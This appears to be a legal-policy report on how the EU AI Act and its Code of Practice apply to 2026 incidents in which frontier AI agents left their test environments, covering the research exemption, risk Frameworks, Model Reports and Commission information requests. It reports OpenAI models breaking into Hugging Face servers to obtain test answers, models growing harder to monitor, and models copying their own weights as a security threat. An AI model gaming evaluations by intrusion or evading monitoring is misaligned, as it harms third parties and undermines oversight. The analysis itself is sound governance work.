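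The status of Anthropic's Mythos 5 is harder to determine. Under the Act, a model is on the market once its provider has made it available in the Union, even without a general release, so supplying it to a few business partners there could be enough. But Boursorama reports that the US government has severely restricted the distribution of Mythos outside the United States, and that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could test it only after months of negotiations. If no partner in the Union had access to Mythos 5 at the time of the incidents, it would count as unreleased under EU law even though customers elsewhere were using it. The other two versions of Claude would need the same check.

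### Risks that arise during development

The Commission can also rely on Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release or use. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who say the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the exemption for research.

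This argument is about whether the companies assessed risk properly, not whether they owed the AI Office a report. The duty to report is in Article 55(1)(c), which does not mention development. A defender of the companies could say that the legislators left it out deliberately, since they included it in the duty to assess risk. But the omission is weak evidence, because the paragraph on reporting does not mention release or use either. Recital 115 supports the Commission's side because it links the reporting duty to development as well as use. The Code's commitment on incident reports, which both companies have signed, also supports the Commission because it covers a model's whole life.

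Supporters of the exemption must then explain what "development" means in Article 55. They could say that it covers work on a model after its first release, such as further training and new versions, or that a provider must look back at the risks of development once it decides to sell a model. Both readings give the word some meaning without extending the Act to models that never reach the market. The reference to development therefore strongly supports a duty concerning Sol, but gives much weaker support for a duty concerning a model that OpenAI kept to itself.

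Andrš argues more broadly that companies cannot assume a model falls outside the Act just because they keep it in-house. The issue goes beyond testing, since AI companies already use AI systems heavily in their own research, including work on new models. A model that writes code for a company's researchers every day is in use, even if it has no customers.

Recital 97 of the Act can be cited for either position. It excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as these processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it also provides that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations, and it describes the exclusion of models before release as covering only those whose "sole purpose" is research, development and prototyping. The exclusion would fit OpenAI's internal model well if the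 model existed only for experiments, but OpenAI would have more difficulty relying on the recital if the model also helped to run or improve a commercial service.

### Testing in real-world conditions

The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A model that breaks into a company's live servers during a test is acting in the real world in the ordinary sense, so the exclusion might seem not to apply.

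The Act's definition is narrower than the phrase suggests. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* summarises it as temporary testing outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities, to gather data and check compliance with the rules. This describes a planned trial, such as a hospital trying a diagnostic tool on consenting patients. OpenAI intended its test to stay in a sealed environment. It had not arranged a trial at Hugging Face, and nobody there had agreed to take part.

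Anthropic's case is somewhat closer to the definition. Its models had internet access from the start because of the misunderstanding with Irregular, so the evaluation unintentionally ran outside a sealed environment. A court that looked only at the test conditions could decide that the exemption did not apply. But the definition also depends on the purpose of the test, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular was trying to gather data from the three organisations.

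Under the narrow definition, a developer that carefully plans a real-world trial loses the exemption, while one that accidentally exposes outsiders to its model may keep it. This strange result is a good reason to doubt that the legislators thought about accidents at all, as Scannell suggests, but a less convincing reason to stretch the definition to cover them, since it clearly describes something else.

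### Models that leave the test environment

According to Bot Mutiny, a Commission official who asked not to be named told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market, as in the case of Hugging Face. Euronews reports that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

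Regnier, the Commission spokesman, goes slightly further on the record in Boursorama, saying that the Act can apply to any provider from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, for example through a cyberattack. Virkkunen made the broadest claim in an interview reported in Cointelegraph's *La responsabile tecnologica dell’UE afferma che il blocco può gestire i rischi*, saying that the Act covers the entire life cycle of these models.

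By Anthropic's account, Claude did not escape from anything, so the incident would not meet the anonymous official's criterion. Regnier's phrase "loss of control" fits better, although Anthropic could reply that the fault lay in how people had configured the test.

Under Article 2(8), the exemption ends when a model goes on the market or into service. Neither version of the Commission's test appears in that provision. Scannell told Euronews that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent has been put into service because it escaped during development. He is probably right, because putting a system into service means its first use for its intended purpose, and OpenAI's models were not intended to break into another company to find test answers.

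A better argument for the Commission is that the exemption protects activities, and that an intrusion into someone else's servers is no longer testing. OpenAI's evaluation would remain exempt, but what its models did at Hugging Face would not. This reading fits the exemption's purpose of letting developers experiment before they sell anything, and it does not require treating an escaped agent as a product. The companies could object that the intrusion resulted directly from the test and cannot be separated from it.

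Even if the Commission established that the exemption had ended, it would still have to show that Article 55 applied, because the end of an exemption does not create a duty to report. It would have to show that the company provided a systemic-risk model on the EU market and that this model was linked to the incident. For OpenAI, the Commission could point to Sol. If only the unreleased model had been involved, the comparison with an escaped virus would be a good argument for changing the law, but it would not show that current law requires a report.

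There also needs to be evidence of an effect on the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and Punto Informatico lists European websites among the targets of that year's agent incidents, but the three organisations in Anthropic's case remain unnamed. Bloomberg reports that the Commission asked in October whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. The Commission was therefore still collecting evidence of such an effect when its official presented the Hugging Face case as an example.

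### What a court would have to decide

The dispute could reach the EU courts if the Commission found that a company had broken the Act and the company challenged the decision. Punto Informatico expects the Commission's broad interpretation to cause legal clashes.

The Commission's simplest case would rely on Sol alone. A court could hold that the exemption does not cover tests of a model already on the market, and that Sol contributed to the intrusion, without deciding anything about unreleased models. The Commission would have to prove Sol's contribution, probably from OpenAI's logs, and answer any claim that OpenAI had until 2027 to bring Sol into compliance.

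If Sol's part was too small, the court would have to decide whether the internal model was legally the same as a product on the market. If not, it would have to choose between the text of the exemption and the Act's purpose of controlling systemic risk. Courts usually interpret exemptions narrowly, which favours the Commission. But a company should be able to tell from the law when it risks a fine, and a test based on escape and market effects would be hard to find in Article 2(8). A court might accept the Commission's interpretation for future cases but refuse to uphold a fine for July 2026.

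The court would also have to find that the event was a serious incident. The OECD entry classes the Hugging Face breach as a disruption of critical infrastructure, but an AI system generated that label, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the label as its official view. The disruption would also have to be irreversible to count as a serious incident under the Act. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits the facts much better, if it covers breaches that cause none of the harms in the Act.

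Timing would further complicate a fine, because both incidents took place before the Commission could impose one. A company that owed a report in July and still had not filed it in August might be in continuing breach. A company that had already given the Commission all the necessary information could argue that there was nothing left to punish.

The Commission can tell providers what it expects before a court rules on the question. Küsters recommends that it clarify how to report incidents that occur in testing before release, through the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism. He draws a comparison with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. Signatories of the Code could voluntarily agree to report these incidents even if the exemption covers them. But neither guidance nor the Code can override Article 2(8),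 so if the exemption applies, only the EU's legislators could make reporting compulsory for every provider.

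## Safety and security documents the AI Office receives

Signatories of the Code of Practice must send the AI Office two documents about risk before anything goes wrong, in addition to incident reports afterwards. The Framework explains how a company assesses the risks of its systemic-risk models and how much risk it will accept. The Model Report applies the Framework to one model and gives the company's reasons for releasing it. The Office needs both because it can conclude little from a test result in a Model Report without knowing the limit set in the Framework.

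| | Framework | Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All of the provider's systemic-risk models | One model, or several that make sense only together |
| First version | Confirmed within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release | Ready by release |
| Delivery to the AI Office | Within five business days of confirmation | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the provider sends an interim report |
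| Regular review | Every 12 months after release | Every six months for the provider's most capable models |
| Redactions in the Office's copy | None | Only those that national security law requires |

A company confirms a document by giving it the approvals that its own internal rules require. Neither document needs the Office's approval.

### The Framework

The Framework sorts risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. For cyberattacks, a company might define one tier as helping a skilled attacker to work faster, and a higher tier as breaking into a well-defended network unaided. The rules that Samwald and colleagues drafted require measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. Signatories must define tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. For other systemic risks, such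 as those to fundamental rights, they can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

The company must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why this method is sound. Its decision must include a safety margin because tests can miss abilities, models can improve after an assessment, and users can get around safeguards. If the company finds a risk unacceptable, it must not continue to develop, sell or use the model until it has reduced the risk. It may have to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

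For each tier, the Framework outlines the safeguards the company would need. It also estimates when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. This estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the Office can later compare it with what happened. The company must also state which points in development trigger quick additional tests, and whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed.

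Another part of the Framework allocates four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. The Code suggests an allocation that signatories can adopt to be presumed compliant. A board committee oversees risk management, the executives in charge of research and products manage the risks, and a separate executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors their work. Auditors or similar staff provide the assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published in October, concentrates on this allocation because it finds this area most in need of clarification, and expands a few paragraphs of the Code into a detailed checklist.

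A provider often has to notify the Commission before the main training run, so its first Framework may be due before it has any test results for the new model. The provider then sets its limits without knowing whether the model will exceed them, which makes it harder to tailor the limits to the results. It can change them later, but every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why.

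Signatories must review the Framework early if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate or they are not following it. Possible reasons include serious incidents, near misses, weakened safeguards and new capabilities. In the review, signatories assess whether the Framework will suit their models over the next 12 months and list any cases in which they broke its rules. The Office would presumably find that list very useful. But the Code expressly requires signatories to send only the Framework and its updates, so the Office may have to ask for the review.

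### The Model Report

The Model Report begins with a description of the model, its training and its abilities. It covers current and likely uses of the model, including any use in developing or testing other models. It also includes the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything) and the topics the model should refuse to help with.

The company must then justify in detail why it accepts the risk, state the safety margins and name foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. It also explains how it decided to proceed and whether external evaluators influenced that decision.

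The report contains all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. The company must describe the tasks, the scoring and the methods it used to bring out the model's full abilities, and compare the risks with and without safeguards. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the Office asks. The samples can show whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability, because it refused or because the test software had a bug.

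The company also describes its safeguards and their limitations, its security measures, and the attackers it intends to keep out. These attackers must include what the Code calls non-state external threats, roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. They also include insiders, a category that covers models that try to copy their own weights. The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download.

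Finally, the company uses the report to outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and to describe anything that materially changes the wider risk landscape. One of the Code's examples is a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

Signatories may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the Office considers that they are acting in good faith. They must send an interim report without delay, but it only needs to give the reasons for proceeding and the changes to the risk landscape. The Office may therefore have the company's conclusion, but not the evaluation results behind it, for up to three weeks while customers are using the model.

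A company must update the report if something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk, such as a serious incident, a new capability or a better test. If the company deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment and the update before it releases the change. In other cases, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish them. The company does not have to make the six-monthly update if the model has not changed or if it will release a more capable one within a month.

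The Code makes further exceptions for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. It then needs no external evaluation, public summary or six-monthly update. Any model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as the reference if the company knows it well enough and has no reason to consider its risks unacceptable. The Office may therefore have to judge a comparison with a model it never received a report on. These exceptions will rarely cover a company's most capable new model but might cover its smaller ones.

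### An invented example: a capability found after release

Suppose a signatory plans its first model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Its Framework defines a cyber tier that a model reaches if it breaks into a simulated company network in 20% of attempts without human help. The signatory promises to offer any such model only to vetted customers. As a safety margin, it will apply this restriction once a model succeeds in 15% of attempts.

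| Date in 2027 | What happens | What reaches the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 8 February | Before training, the company estimates that it will use 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Notification, which the company sends the same day |
| Monday 8 March | The company confirms its Framework on the last permitted day | Full Framework, by 15 March |
| Tuesday 1 June | The company releases the model, which succeeded in 8% of attempts | Model Report, or an interim report followed by the full one by 22 June |
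| Wednesday 1 September | An outside researcher connects the model to new tools, and it succeeds in 35% of attempts. The company restricts access | Nothing yet |
| Friday 24 September | The company finishes a new assessment and confirms an updated report | Updated Model Report, by 1 October |

In March, the Office could ask why the company had chosen 20%, because even a low success rate might be dangerous if an attacker can try thousands of times. In June, it could compare the measured 8% with the 15% limit, read the samples and check which tools the testers had given the model. The Code requires testers to match the skill of the attackers they are worried about, so a test with poor tools would not justify the release.

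The September result raises the question of whether the company should have found the capability earlier. If the new tools were already available in May, its tests were probably too weak. If someone invented them in August, the company may have done nothing wrong. In the updated report, the company should explain when the tools became available and show that the promised restriction is in force. The Office could also check the Framework for when the company expected a model to reach this tier. If the forecast was 2029, the company's other forecasts deserve less trust.

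The company might prefer to raise the tier from 20% to 40% and keep selling the model to everyone. The Code requires the company to justify the number but does not set it. The Office would receive the revised Framework and its changelog within five business days of confirmation, and could ask why the company accepted a risk in September that it had considered unacceptable in March.

The deadline for the update depends partly on who added the tools. If the company had added them in a new version of its own product, it would have had to complete the update before release. Because an outsider added them, the company only has to complete the update within a "reasonable" period. Its six-monthly update would normally be due on 1 December, so if the company delayed until then, the Office might not hear of the capability for three months.

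### What the public can see

The Office receives the Framework in full. A provider may redact a Model Report only where national security laws require it to, but these include the laws of any country that apply to the provider. The US government could therefore limit what an American company shows the Office. Signatories must also keep more detailed records of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after its release, and provide them on request.

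The public receives much less than the AI Office. Signatories must publish summaries of both documents only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and details whose disclosure would weaken their safeguards. The summary of a Model Report must describe the risk assessment results and safeguards in general terms. The Code sets no deadline for publication.

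OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is one such summary. OpenAI describes it as the public version of its Framework under the Code and also uses it to comply with a Californian law on advanced AI. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May, almost ten months after the duties in the AI Act began to apply. According to the announcement, the company's Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Both frameworks are public, but readers cannot compare them with the full version that OpenAI must give the Office.

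Companies often publish a system card, a safety report that accompanies a model's release. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra (2026) covers some of the same topics as a Model Report, including capability tests and monitoring of the model's reasoning. The card does not show what OpenAI told the Office, which may have received more results, different explanations or much the same text.

The confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the Act cover what signatories submit, so outsiders generally cannot tell whether a Model Report arrived on time, what it left out or how the Office responded. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says that by late November 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Such a change belongs in a Model Report. The companies may have omitted it, or they may have reported it and left the Commission with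 further questions.

### Providers that have not signed

A provider that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, does not have to produce a Framework or a Model Report. Instead, it gives the AI Office its own account of how it complies with Article 55. If the provider compares its measures with the Code's, it might explain that it uses a separate internal team instead of external evaluators, and argue that this team is independent enough.

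Article 53(1)(a) also requires non-signatories to keep technical documentation, and the Code cites this duty as a basis for its list of detailed records. Non-signatories therefore probably have to hold much of the same information about architecture and testing, even if they organise it differently.

The Code's fixed dates do not bind companies that have not signed it. The Act does not require these companies to send an update every six months or to supply five samples from each evaluation. The Office can ask for such material, but it first has to know what to ask for. It may also struggle to compare a non-signatory's risk limits with those of other companies if the limits are based on different measures.

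### Evidence chosen by the provider

Most of the evidence in these documents comes from the company that wants to sell the model. The company defines the risk tiers, designs most of the tests, sets the safety margin and decides which results are relevant. The Code restricts these choices by requiring "state-of-the-art" methods, which must go beyond best practice. But the Code defines best practice as the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as best, so the industry partly sets its own standard.

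Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that companies present value judgements as technical methods, and gives two examples from the GPT-6 Astra system card. When Astra refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This may overstate what Astra can do, but counting refusals as failures might have hidden a dangerous ability. OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and released the model anyway, relying mainly on its underlying alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend). More testing would not settle whether that risk was acceptable.

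Martino Lena considers both decisions defensible. She objects that OpenAI does not distinguish them from technical choices in the card and has no duty to do so. She proposes that the Office publish a list of the points in a model's life cycle where such judgements arise, and require companies to explain their decision at each one. The Office could then compare companies and identify outliers.

The Code already covers part of this. A Model Report must explain how the company scored its evaluations and how it decided to proceed, so OpenAI's treatment of refusals should appear there. Signatories must also keep a record of key decisions, which the Office can request. But each company decides how much explanation is enough, and a common list would make it easier to notice when one left something out.

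Three organisations that work on AI policy and safety, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, go further in an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, the most demanding obligations depend on providers' self-declarations, so the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about things like evaluation results and how much computation a company has used.

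### External evaluators and penalties

The Code requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model for each systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. These evaluators need adequate time, information and computing power, as well as access to the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. Under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The Model Report must include any available reports from the evaluators, who keep control over publishing their findings.

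After releasing a model, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it for further research, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions, and normally may not delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. In the invented example, the researcher who found the new capability could have had access under these terms.

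These provisions make it harder to hide a dangerous result, but the signatory still chooses the evaluators. It must explain its choice, and the evaluators must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on it. It is less clear how this applies to a small testing firm that earns most of its income from a few AI companies. A signatory can also release a model without external evaluation if it searched early and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

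Access can also depend on governments. The UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, did not receive Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. The institute's director wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access at the time, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*. The article also cites Politico's report that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share later models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. The Code does not require European evaluators, so a company could comply by using American ones. But the Office would then depend on their reports, and European testers could repeat the work only after release.

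Penalties are another reason for companies to be truthful. Under Article 91, the Commission can formally demand documents and information, and it can fine companies for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security. One set of the first requests, in August 2026, included questions about external evaluations.

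The penalty for misleading answers applies to replies to formal requests, not to the Model Reports that signatories send under the Code, although a false report could show that the company had broken its other duties. The Office can close much of this gap by repeating important questions in a formal request. A company would then risk a fine if it claimed that a model had failed a test it had passed. But an accurate description of a poorly designed test is not misleading, so the Office needs technical staff to notice the poor design.

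Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that the EU has added 38 staff to the AI Office to monitor AI companies. The Office has also hired outside researchers, including specialists from METR, a Californian research organisation, according to 24 Chasa's *Страхове от AI разтърсиха Силициевата долина, Европа обаче остава спокойна*, which relays a Politico article. METR's experience is useful, but OpenAI researchers also brought it in to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, so the Office would need to manage possible conflicts of interest.

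Employees can tell the AI Office what a report omits. The Office's whistleblower tool lets them answer follow-up questions anonymously. For example, an engineer could tell officials about a test result missing from a Model Report and help them find the records. The Office cannot count on such disclosures because they depend on someone being willing to come forward.

Claims about computation are harder to check than claims about a model's abilities. An external evaluator can repeat a cyber test, but can't determine how many operations were used in training by testing the finished model. If a provider underestimated the total, its model could appear to fall below the 10^25 threshold, and the Office might then receive neither document unless the Commission designated the model as having systemic risk. Detecting the underestimate would require evidence such as training logs or data-centre records,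 which the provider or its cloud supplier holds.

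## Requests for information

Article 91 of the AI Act allows the Commission to demand information that a provider has not volunteered. The Commission first used this power in August 2026, about three weeks after the power took effect. In November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions because the incident reports it had received did not fully describe what had happened over the summer.

### What the Commission can demand

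*Article 91* of the AI Act allows the Commission to request the documentation that providers must draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information it needs to assess their compliance. The documentation includes the technical file on each model, which providers keep and hand over only on request. "Additional information" is much broader and could include raw test logs, the minutes of a meeting that approved a release, or a written answer to a question that no existing document addresses.

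The requested information must be necessary for assessing compliance. A provider could object to questions about an accident in testing by arguing that the Act exempts testing, so there is no compliance to assess. This objection is weak because the Commission often needs the facts to determine whether the Act applies. For example, it needs to know what the released model GPT-5.6 Sol contributed to the Hugging Face intrusion before it can tell whether the exemption covers the intrusion.

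The Commission can also request information under Article 91 when there has been no serious incident. It can ask about a near miss or a suspicious test result without first proving that the provider should have reported it. It can therefore obtain information without resolving much of the dispute about incidents in testing.

In each request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Article 91 does not say how long the deadline must be. In the invented hospital case, the Commission might cite Article 91(1), say that it wants to check whether the provider reported the loss of records on time, and ask for the logs that arrived on 3 March and any internal messages about them.

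Before sending a request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. Article 91 does not describe how this works, but the Office would most obviously use it to find out what records exist, so that it can request only the relevant ones. The dialogue is optional, so a provider could hardly refuse to answer a request because the Office had skipped it. The Commission can also send a request on behalf of the scientific panel if the panel shows that it needs the information for its work.

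The provider or its representative must answer the request. If the provider is a company, someone with legal authority to act for it must answer. Lawyers may submit the answer, but the company remains fully responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

Article 91 applies only to providers of general-purpose models, so the Commission cannot use it to question Hugging Face about the intrusion, or Irregular, Anthropic's evaluation partner, about how it configured the tests. The article also gives the Commission no right to enter a provider's offices or interview its engineers. According to Mondaq, the Office does have those powers over AI systems it exclusively supervises, including those whose provider also made the underlying model. In principle, it could therefore inspect OpenAI's premises to investigate ChatGPT. For the model behind ChatGPT, the Commission can send written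 questions or evaluate the model under Article 92, which lets it demand access to the model through an API or to the source code.

### Confidentiality

Answers to these requests are likely to contain trade secrets and details of security measures. The confidentiality rules in Article 78 protect these answers, as they protect Model Reports. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds rules for formal proceedings, which can end in a fine. The Commission must not disclose business secrets from these proceedings, except as the Act and the rules on access to its file allow. It can require companies to mark information they consider confidential.

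A provider that receives preliminary findings against it can ask to see the Commission's file. Suppose the Commission accused OpenAI of inadequate monitoring and cited a reply from Anthropic as a comparison. OpenAI would get a version without Anthropic's secrets. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts could normally read the full reply, but only on terms the Commission had approved and if they agreed not to share the contents. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document even from these advisers. A company that answers frankly therefore runs a small risk that a competitor's advisers will read its reply.

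### Reports, informal questions and investigations

Providers send incident reports and Model Reports in response to events such as an accident or the release of a new model, and the Code largely determines what the reports contain. With requests for information, the Commission decides when to ask and what to ask. It can ask several companies the same question and compare their answers, or ask one company about something that no standard document covers.

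The Commission can also ask for information informally. Its July contacts with the two companies, reported in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, were informal. A company can decline to answer an informal question, and the warning about fines in Article 91 does not apply to its answers. Asking informally may be quicker when a company wants to cooperate, but the Commission has less to rely on if the company leaves something out.

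A request does not mean that the Commission has found a breach, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) describes requests as a step before any formal investigation, but Euronews wrote in October that the EU "is investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic. Both descriptions are defensible. The implementing regulation refers to "investigations" that the Commission may undertake before it opens proceedings, and in that sense the Commission had been investigating since August. It had not opened proceedings by 4 December 2026. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information".

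### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on Monday 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models. Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, as saying the Commission had made the requests that week.

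Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but the press had already reported the first requests on 26 August. The 29th was a Saturday, and Boursorama mentions that Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, which may explain the mistake.

The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that it wanted to know how they protected their models and physical infrastructure, especially how they would stop people or an AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they gave external evaluators, what they did with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitored how a model was used after release.

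A signatory's Model Report should already cover much of this, including its security measures and any external evaluations. The Commission may have asked again because the reports lacked detail, or because it wanted to be able to fine companies for misleading answers. Some recipients may not have signed the Code, and so would not have sent Model Reports. The question about recommendations goes further than the others, because a company can give evaluators plenty of access and then ignore their advice. The Commission could only discover this by asking what had changed as a result.

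The Commission sent a separate set of questions, about copyright, to more than 30 companies. Euractiv reports that these companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not replied to informal questions about copyright. The Commission had therefore asked at least some of them informally before it used its formal power.

Several press reports merge the two sets of requests. Borak (2026) writes in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests about safety, security and how they train their models. Arab48 similarly reports that the Commission is reviewing the safety measures of more than 30 companies. Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, made this easy to misunderstand by saying in TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*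 that the requests went to more than 30 companies "in two main areas", without saying how many companies received each kind. Euractiv's account is more precise and draws on an interview with Virkkunen, so the safety questions probably went to a smaller group.

Mätzler describes the requests somewhat differently. He says the AI Office expected all recipients to have checked whether their models fell under the rules, prepared their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. The Office also asked providers of systemic-risk models about Article 55. This suggests that some companies received questions on several subjects together, which would help explain why journalists merged the two sets.

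It is unclear which companies the Commission questioned about safety. Virkkunen told Euractiv in August that the request did not concern every provider, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. She did not say whether she meant the structured dialogue in Article 91. But in November, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, she said the request had gone to all the main AI companies. She may have been speaking loosely, or the Commission may have sent more requests in the meantime.

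Regnier refused to name any recipients, saying these were "simple requests for information" and that dialogue with the companies was continuing. In October, Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic in an interview reported in dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026), and said several Chinese companies had also received binding requests. The Commission evidently does not treat recipients' identities as confidential in every case. The contents of the requests and replies remain secret, so the public knows the questions mainly from what Virkkunen and the Commission's spokespeople have chosen to mention.

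### Whether a company can ignore a simple request

According to Mätzler, the title of the requests also included Regnier's word "simple", but the requests were less simple than the title suggested. The word also has a legal meaning. For AI systems under the Office's exclusive supervision, Mondaq distinguishes simple requests from those the Office makes by formal decision. A company does not have to answer a simple request, but it can be fined if it answers with incorrect or misleading information.

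Article 91 does not make this distinction for models. It says the provider "shall supply the information requested", so answering is not optional. Accounts differ on the penalty for not answering. According to Mondaq, a provider that ignores a request risks the same maximum fine as one that gives a misleading answer. Euractiv writes that the Commission can respond to silence with a new request, and that a company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. Euractiv may be describing how the Commission intends to proceed, and Mondaq the most it could do. Article 91 requires the Commission to warn providers only about fines for inaccurate or incomplete answers, so a company that had ignored a single request could at least argue that it was never warned of a fine for not answering.

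The Commission has not had to settle the point. It was reviewing replies by 11 October, according to Arab48, and Virkkunen said in November that every company had answered. She did not comment on the quality of the replies, which could still be incomplete.

### The follow-up to OpenAI and Anthropic

On Friday 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about the summer's incidents. Virkkunen told four Portuguese news outlets about the questions a few days later, and DN and ECO both report the date they were sent.

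Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, writes that the Commission asked the two companies in October for details of the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. These appear to be the same questions, and Virkkunen's date is more reliable because she gave it on the record within days. The October date may come from that month's press coverage. According to Bot Mutiny, a Euronews article of 14 October linked the Commission's requests to the two incidents, but the remarks by Virkkunen that it quotes are about the August subjects of security, external evaluation and monitoring. The Commission may also have contacted the companies separately in October.

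According to DN, Virkkunen wanted to know how many incidents there had been, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had corrected their practices. Uuk summarises a similar list from a Commission spokesperson that also covers reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Incident reports under the Code should answer some of these questions but not others:

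| Question in November | What complete incident reports would contain |
|---|---|
| How many incidents occurred? | No total. Reports cover only events that meet the threshold, and one series can cover several similar incidents |
| Which ones affected the EU? | The harm and the people or groups who suffered it, from which the Office could often work out the location |
| Which models were involved? | The name of the model |
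| What did the company change? | Its response to that incident, but not necessarily wider changes to its safety practices |
| Are new models harder to monitor? | Nothing, unless this helped to cause the incident. The subject belongs in the Model Report |

The question about which models were involved is the most revealing, because an initial incident report must already name the model. Both companies had disclosed the incidents more than three months before 6 November. If they had also filed full reports on all of them, the Commission would have known the answer, so it may have lacked reports on some incidents or received incomplete ones. The question does not prove that a report was missing, because officials sometimes ask for information they already have, either to check it or to obtain it in a form that carries penalties.

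OpenAI had already answered part of the last question in its public system card for GPT-6 Astra. The Commission presumably wanted to know what OpenAI had done about the problem and whether Anthropic had it too.

The Commission asked only OpenAI and Anthropic these questions, although Virkkunen said that other companies had also had incidents. Borak mentions hacking incidents involving Meta's models. Meta has not signed the Code and so has no fixed reporting deadlines, which makes a formal request more useful with Meta than with OpenAI or Anthropic.

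It is unclear when the replies were due. Uuk's newsletter described the follow-up questions in its 24 November issue. On 4 December, the spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission was assessing replies from both companies, but did not distinguish between the August and November questions. The Commission already had the August replies before it sent the follow-up, so the spokesperson probably meant that at least some answers to the November questions had also arrived.

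### Why the Office lacked a full picture

Virkkunen confirmed to ECO that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act required. She also said that they sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. These statements are more consistent with a system that misses incidents than with one that companies ignore altogether, but they do not show why the Office missed the incidents.

One explanation is that the law did not require reports on some of these events. Virkkunen told DN that companies must always report any incident, but Article 55 covers only serious incidents, and the definition leaves out most events that cause no lasting harm. The exemption for testing may exclude other events, as Küsters argues for the Hugging Face intrusion. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and legal experts were asking whether the Act needed updating for this reason.

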